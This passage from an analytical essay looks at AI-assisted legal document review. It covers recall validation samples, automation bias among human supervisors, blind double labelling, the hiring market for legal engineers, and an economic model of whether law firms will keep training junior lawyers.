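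Lawyers often describe samples in a way that hides this problem. They quote a margin of error of two percentage points, the figure in the Cerebras agreement, for a sample of about 2,400 documents. That margin applies to a share of all the documents sampled, not to recall. At 1% richness, 2,400 documents would contain about 24 responsive ones, and the margin for a recall estimate of 88% would be about 13 points. Cormack and Grossman's *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that a sample of this size may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

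### Checking people and software together

The opioid team passed its elusion test because the test covered only documents the reviewers had never read. Cameron points out a second weakness in the test. When a reviewer wrongly rejects a document, active-learning software trains on that decision and ranks similar documents lower. If the same team then reads the elusion sample with the same misunderstanding, it will reject those documents too and report that nothing is missing.

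A better check uses a sample from the whole collection, regardless of how the software or reviewers handled each document. An expert from outside the team reads the sample without seeing any labels, and the manager compares the expert's decisions with the list of documents that the client is about to hand over. A relevant document in the sample that isn't on the list counts as missing, whether the software or a reviewer excluded it.

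*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* makes the same argument about keyword searches and manual review, which some vendors and commentators want to exempt from validation because lawyers never used to validate them. In JND's project, searches and other limits removed about three quarters of the documents before the model read anything. A sample of the remaining quarter can't reveal what the searches left out. A sample of the whole collection could, but the expert would have to read more documents because richness would probably be lower.

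An outsourcer that runs a document review shouldn't be the only one to evaluate its quality. Another outsourcer could sell that evaluation, and its customers might include the other side in the lawsuit, which would be unusual for an outsourcer. This would be skilled work, but there isn't much of it.

All of this works only for labels. The same software can also write summaries and chronologies, which Cameron notes have no yes-or-no answer key. He credits Maura Grossman with the observation that a citation shows the software used the right document, but not that it interpreted the document correctly. Supervisors of this work have to read the source documents, so sampling saves them less time.

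### Do people supervise well?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the research and distinguishes between two kinds of error, following bad advice and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Second-level reviewers who read only flagged documents can avoid the first kind but can't catch the second, because they never see the documents the machine missed.

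*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports the experiment closest to document labelling, in which 410 online workers made more than 7,000 judgments on subjective questions. Those who saw a language model's suggestions weren't faster, but they were more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels to grade the model, its F1 score for some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

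The same thing could happen to a validation sample. If the expert in the opioid test had seen the tool's labels and deferred to them on five of its nine misses, the sample would have seemed to hold 68 responsive documents instead of 73. The expert's errors would have raised the tool's measured recall to 64 out of 68, or 94%.

Unlike lawyers, online workers don't have a review protocol to follow or a licence to lose. Still, professional reviewers often disagree about which documents are responsive, so the task is more subjective than it sounds. The opioid expert also changed some labels after he saw the tool's reasons, though he kept most of them.

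A legal experiment gave a more encouraging result. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an AI assistant for the Los Angeles court, which receives up to 30,000 requests a year for judgments against people who didn't respond to a debt claim. The court's lawyers have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that it should have refused judgment in 4% of them and awarded less in another 10%.

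The assistant checks each requirement and highlights the passages that support its recommendation. In a controlled test with 66 law students, those who had it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest where the students would otherwise have had to search through many pages. Despite the average gain, the assistant may have misled students in some cases, and the students had more time than the court's staff. Even so, the task resembles checking a contract against a playbook.

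*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on legal decisions, is also reassuring. Computer-generated risk scores had at most a very modest effect on judges, and the review found no evidence of over-reliance. In one study, the recommendations lost influence over time.

These results don't necessarily conflict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. A judge decides one person's case, in public and under her own name. A second-level reviewer with 24,500 flagged documents and a deadline works under nearly opposite conditions. Temple Law School's *WHY DOES MY LAWYER BRAIN DEFER TO A I?* (2026) cites research suggesting that people with a high workload focus on their manual tasks and stop watching the automated system. It also describes an experiment in which people kept relying on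 a system after it had made an obvious mistake.

The Minnesota professors who tested law students with Gemini advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or under artificial time pressure, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Managed review often involves both. Judging supervisors by documents per hour strongly encourages them to accept the software's decisions.

### Label first, look later

A simple remedy is to hide the software's answer until the person has decided. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project to label short texts in several languages, worked this way. People labelled a large batch first, the researchers then revealed the model's labels, and an expert settled the disagreements. The model found some examples that people had overlooked, so the project benefited from its labels without letting them influence people's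 initial decisions.

In document review this is blind double labelling, in which a person and the software label the same documents independently and a senior lawyer resolves any differences. Doing this for every document would cost as much as the old first-level review, so it makes sense only for samples. Double labelling a tenth of the 10,070 flagged documents would have taken the opioid team about 20 hours.

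A manager could also use the sample to test the supervisors, by showing half of them the software's labels and hiding the labels from the rest. If the supervisors who see the labels agree with the software much more often, some of that agreement is probably deference, and the manager shouldn't count it as checking.

Supervision also depends on what the software shows people. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers, while evidence they could verify made them less likely to. *Trusting the Tool* adds that explanations help when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. By that reasoning, a supervisor should see the quoted sentence about the leaking seal, but perhaps not the software's explanation of why it is responsive. Quotations help only with documents the software flagged, so somebody still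 has to read a sample of the rest to find the ones it missed.

### Who is hiring supervisors?

"Legal engineer" is the fashionable title for lawyers who turn legal work into instructions for software. *The rise of the legal engineer* (Krajelis, 2026) describes Jana Elmore, a New York litigation associate with ten years' experience and no technical background, who became a legal engineer at the legal AI company Legora. Elmore calls legal engineers translators between the technology and the profession. David Wang, the chief innovation officer of the law firm Cooley, says the term still has no fixed definition. It can cover almost anything between advising clients and writing software, so counts of legal engineers are rough.

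The best count comes from Firm Prospects and is reported in LawFuel's *Harvey Comes Calling As BigLaw Associates Trade the Billable Hour* (2026). It recorded 46 lawyers who left the 200 highest-grossing American firms for AI companies in the first half of 2026. Harvey hired 22 of them, Anthropic eight, and OpenAI and Legora five each. Only 15 became legal engineers. The others went into research, strategy and bringing products to market, and Law360's *BigLaw Talent Flows To AI Firms, Often Beyond Legal* says many of the moves were to work outside the legal field.

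The 46 made up 0.3% of the 15,988 moves that Firm Prospects recorded, and are too few to fill two review teams of 24, the size of the team in the opioid test. Forty of the 46 were associates at large firms, not contract attorneys. A reviewer who loses a project in Ohio or Noida is competing for these jobs with people like Elmore, who will usually get them.

Law firms are hiring too. Cooley was recruiting for 14 technology positions as it built its AI subsidiary, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026). Global Legal Post's *Demand for AI experience drives lateral associate hiring increase, study finds* reports that firms want experienced associates who know AI to staff the dedicated teams they are building. Demand for lawyers in general was also strong, with the 200 largest firms posting 31% more new jobs in the second quarter of 2026 than a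 year earlier, according to SurePoint's *Legal Hiring Remained Resilient Throughout Q2*. But those postings don't show how many of the new lawyers will supervise document review, and the number may be almost none.

Consultants in this field say there aren't enough people with both legal and technical skills. Mary O'Carroll, who runs a legal engineering consultancy, told Krajelis that this shortage now holds firms back more than the technology does. She benefits if clients believe that, but it may well be true. Even so, the shortage could be in a very small job market, in which case filling it wouldn't help many reviewers.

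One legal engineer can also replace many hours of legal work. Miranda Hatch left the law firm Cleary Gottlieb and helped Norm Ai build a tool that reviews credit agreements in bankruptcy cases. LawFuel's *Lawyers Are Training AI to Do the Work They Used to Hate* (2026) reports that the tool does in 15 minutes work that used to take an associate 50 to 100 hours. The 15 minutes presumably don't include checking the output, but 20 to 40 uses a year could still replace most of one associate's 2,000 hours.

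Outsourcers could retrain their reviewers, but they don't seem to publish how many they have retrained or what those people do now. They may need few specialists, because those at JND worked about one hour for every 225 hours of first-level reading that the software replaced. At that ratio, retraining one reviewer in a hundred would produce more than twice as many specialists as the work requires. Outsourcers would do better to train people for privilege review and contract negotiation, where clients still need more human hours.

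New graduates may not arrive with the habit of checking AI output either. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 law students in India, where formal training in AI appeared to be limited. Students who had repeatedly met invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never met one. The researchers think students start to check after a bad experience. It could also be that students who already check are the ones who notice invented citations.

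### Who paid for juniors to learn?

Supervisors need judgment, which junior lawyers have traditionally developed by doing routine work for clients. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano explains that a firm could bill a first-year associate at $400 to $600 an hour for contract review, which covered her salary and training. Without that income, the firm would be reluctant to train her, because a competitor could hire her as soon as she became useful. The economist Gary Becker identified this poaching problem long before AI.

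In *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), Garicano and Rayo ask when such an apprenticeship survives. Juniors can't afford to pay for their training, so they pay by doing menial tasks. AI now does some of those tasks for almost nothing, which makes a beginner less valuable. It may also make fully trained lawyers more productive, so there is more to gain from becoming one. The outcome depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio:

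ratio = output of a fully trained lawyer ÷ output of a junior who is just good enough to beat AI

If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is certain to be at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI. Below that, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI can end it.

A simplified version of the argument explains where the number e comes from. Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces 100 units a year, and a junior and her firm both value a payment 20% less for each year they wait. The junior gives the firm everything she produces until her training ends, but she can leave at any time and live on what she can already produce. She will leave if the firm teaches her too quickly and produce little if it teaches her too slowly, so the firm does best by letting her output grow by 20% a year, just enough to make staying worthwhile.

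With T years of training and an annual discount rate r, she starts at an output of 100 × e^(−rT). Her output grows as fast as the firm discounts it, so each year is worth as much to the firm today as the first:

gain to the firm = T × 100 × e^(−rT)

This is largest when T = 1/r, or five years, in which case she starts at 100 ÷ e, about 37. AI that can do only the work of someone below 37 changes nothing. If AI can do the work of someone above 37, the firm has to start her at a higher level and has less left to teach her.

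| Output of a junior who just beats AI | Output when fully trained | Ratio | Years of training | Gain to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 or less | 100 | at least 2.72 | 5.0 | 184 |
| 50 | 100 | 2.00 | 3.5 | 173 |
| 80 | 100 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 89 |
| 95 | 100 | 1.05 | 0.3 | 24 |
| 80 | 220 | 2.75 | 5.0 | 405 |

The gain from training hardly changes at first and then drops quickly. If partners' teaching time costs the firm 100, training is still profitable in the second row but not in the third. In the last row, AI is as good as in the third, but it also more than doubles what a trained lawyer can do, so the gain from training is larger than in any other row.

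Nobody seems to have measured the ratio for lawyers. It is probably much higher for a future partner than for a first-level reviewer, because even an excellent reviewer mainly produces labels. We can also learn little from the model about contract attorneys, whom agencies hire by the project and have no reason to train for five years.

Garicano and Rayo look at a single senior and a single junior. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) extends the idea to the whole economy, where automation also changes which experts the juniors learn from. A firm that stops training can hire from its competitors for a while, but if every firm stops, there will eventually be no experienced people to hire. Law firms' current preference for experienced associates is consistent with the early stage of this process, though it has other plausible causes.

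Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) lists some ways to pay for training, all of which move the cost from the client to someone else. Juniors could agree to work for less for a time after they qualify, or the government could offer grants and loans. Universities could teach students enough to start above the level of AI. Garicano mentions a Singaporean scheme that refunds employers up to 90% of wage costs while they provide certified training.

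### Did routine review teach much?

In Canadian Lawyer's *AI is making the partner the new bottleneck in law firms* (2026), Paul Saunders, a partner at the Canadian firm Stewart McKelvey, recalls learning how contracts work by going through leases line by line for due diligence. A junior who uploads hundreds of leases and receives a summary doesn't get that practice. In *If AI does the junior work*, Ng (2026) remembers first drafts that came back covered in comments, and a precedent that seemed perfect until someone more experienced explained why it wasn't.

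In Ng's examples, the junior formed a view and a senior lawyer corrected it, which rarely happens in first-level review. A reviewer who labels 50 emails an hour has 72 seconds for each, and a supervisor re-reads only a sample of them, so the reviewer may never find out which labels were wrong. She learns the facts of one dispute and some patience, but could probably learn most of what is useful in a few days.

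In *I thought AI would take my legal job*, Feng (2026), a first-year associate in Canada, makes the related complaint that new lawyers often receive isolated tasks without the history of the deal or the client's priorities, and don't know enough to see why the task matters. She asks AI the basic questions she would be embarrassed to put to a partner, such as why a clause takes a certain form, and then takes a better question to the partner. This is one person's experience at an office built around AI, but many lawyers will recognize her description of the old system.

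The history of outsourcing also suggests that firms can train lawyers without first-level review. Contract attorneys and Indian companies took over much of this work from associates in the 2000s, and large firms went on producing partners. If labelling documents had been essential to training, the damage should have appeared by now. This evidence is indirect, because nobody seems to have compared lawyers who did a lot of review with those who did little. It also doesn't settle the matter for work on contracts such as leases, more of which stayed with associates. Losing that work will probably hurt their training more than losing email review.

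### What firms have tried

So far, firms have mostly announced advice rather than tested training. Saunders wants them to bring juniors into client meetings and boardrooms, and to pay senior lawyers for coaching instead of treating it as a favour. This would take more of the time firms are already short of. Erin Cowling, who runs a network of freelance lawyers in Toronto, says in the same article that associates now finish faster, but a partner still has to review all their work. Another partner, Allison Speigel, still wants to read the documents herself even when an AI summary is completely correct.

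Some senior lawyers believe AI is already doing harm. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* describes a report by a behavioural consultancy, which concludes that reliance on machines is impairing lawyers' judgment, especially among juniors. The consultancy interviewed 16 leaders of commercial law firms in autumn 2025. Their interviews show that they are worried, but don't establish that AI is impairing lawyers' judgment. The consultancy could also profit from its recommendation that firms retrain lawyers' habits.

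The Minnesota trial directly measured learning over a few hours. The researchers had predicted that students who used AI for their first memo would understand the law less well afterwards. But when the students answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or the source materials, those who had used AI showed no such loss. The researchers still warn that skills may weaken over years of use, which a trial this short can't detect.

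Validation samples could provide some of the missing practice. A junior could label the 1,000 documents before seeing the software's or the expert's answers, then go through the disagreements with the expert. Reading them would take her about 20 hours, and she would get far more correction than first-level reviewers did. At $300 an hour, her reading would add $6,000 to the client's bill. In return, the client would get a second set of independent labels, which it could use to judge how reliable the expert's are.
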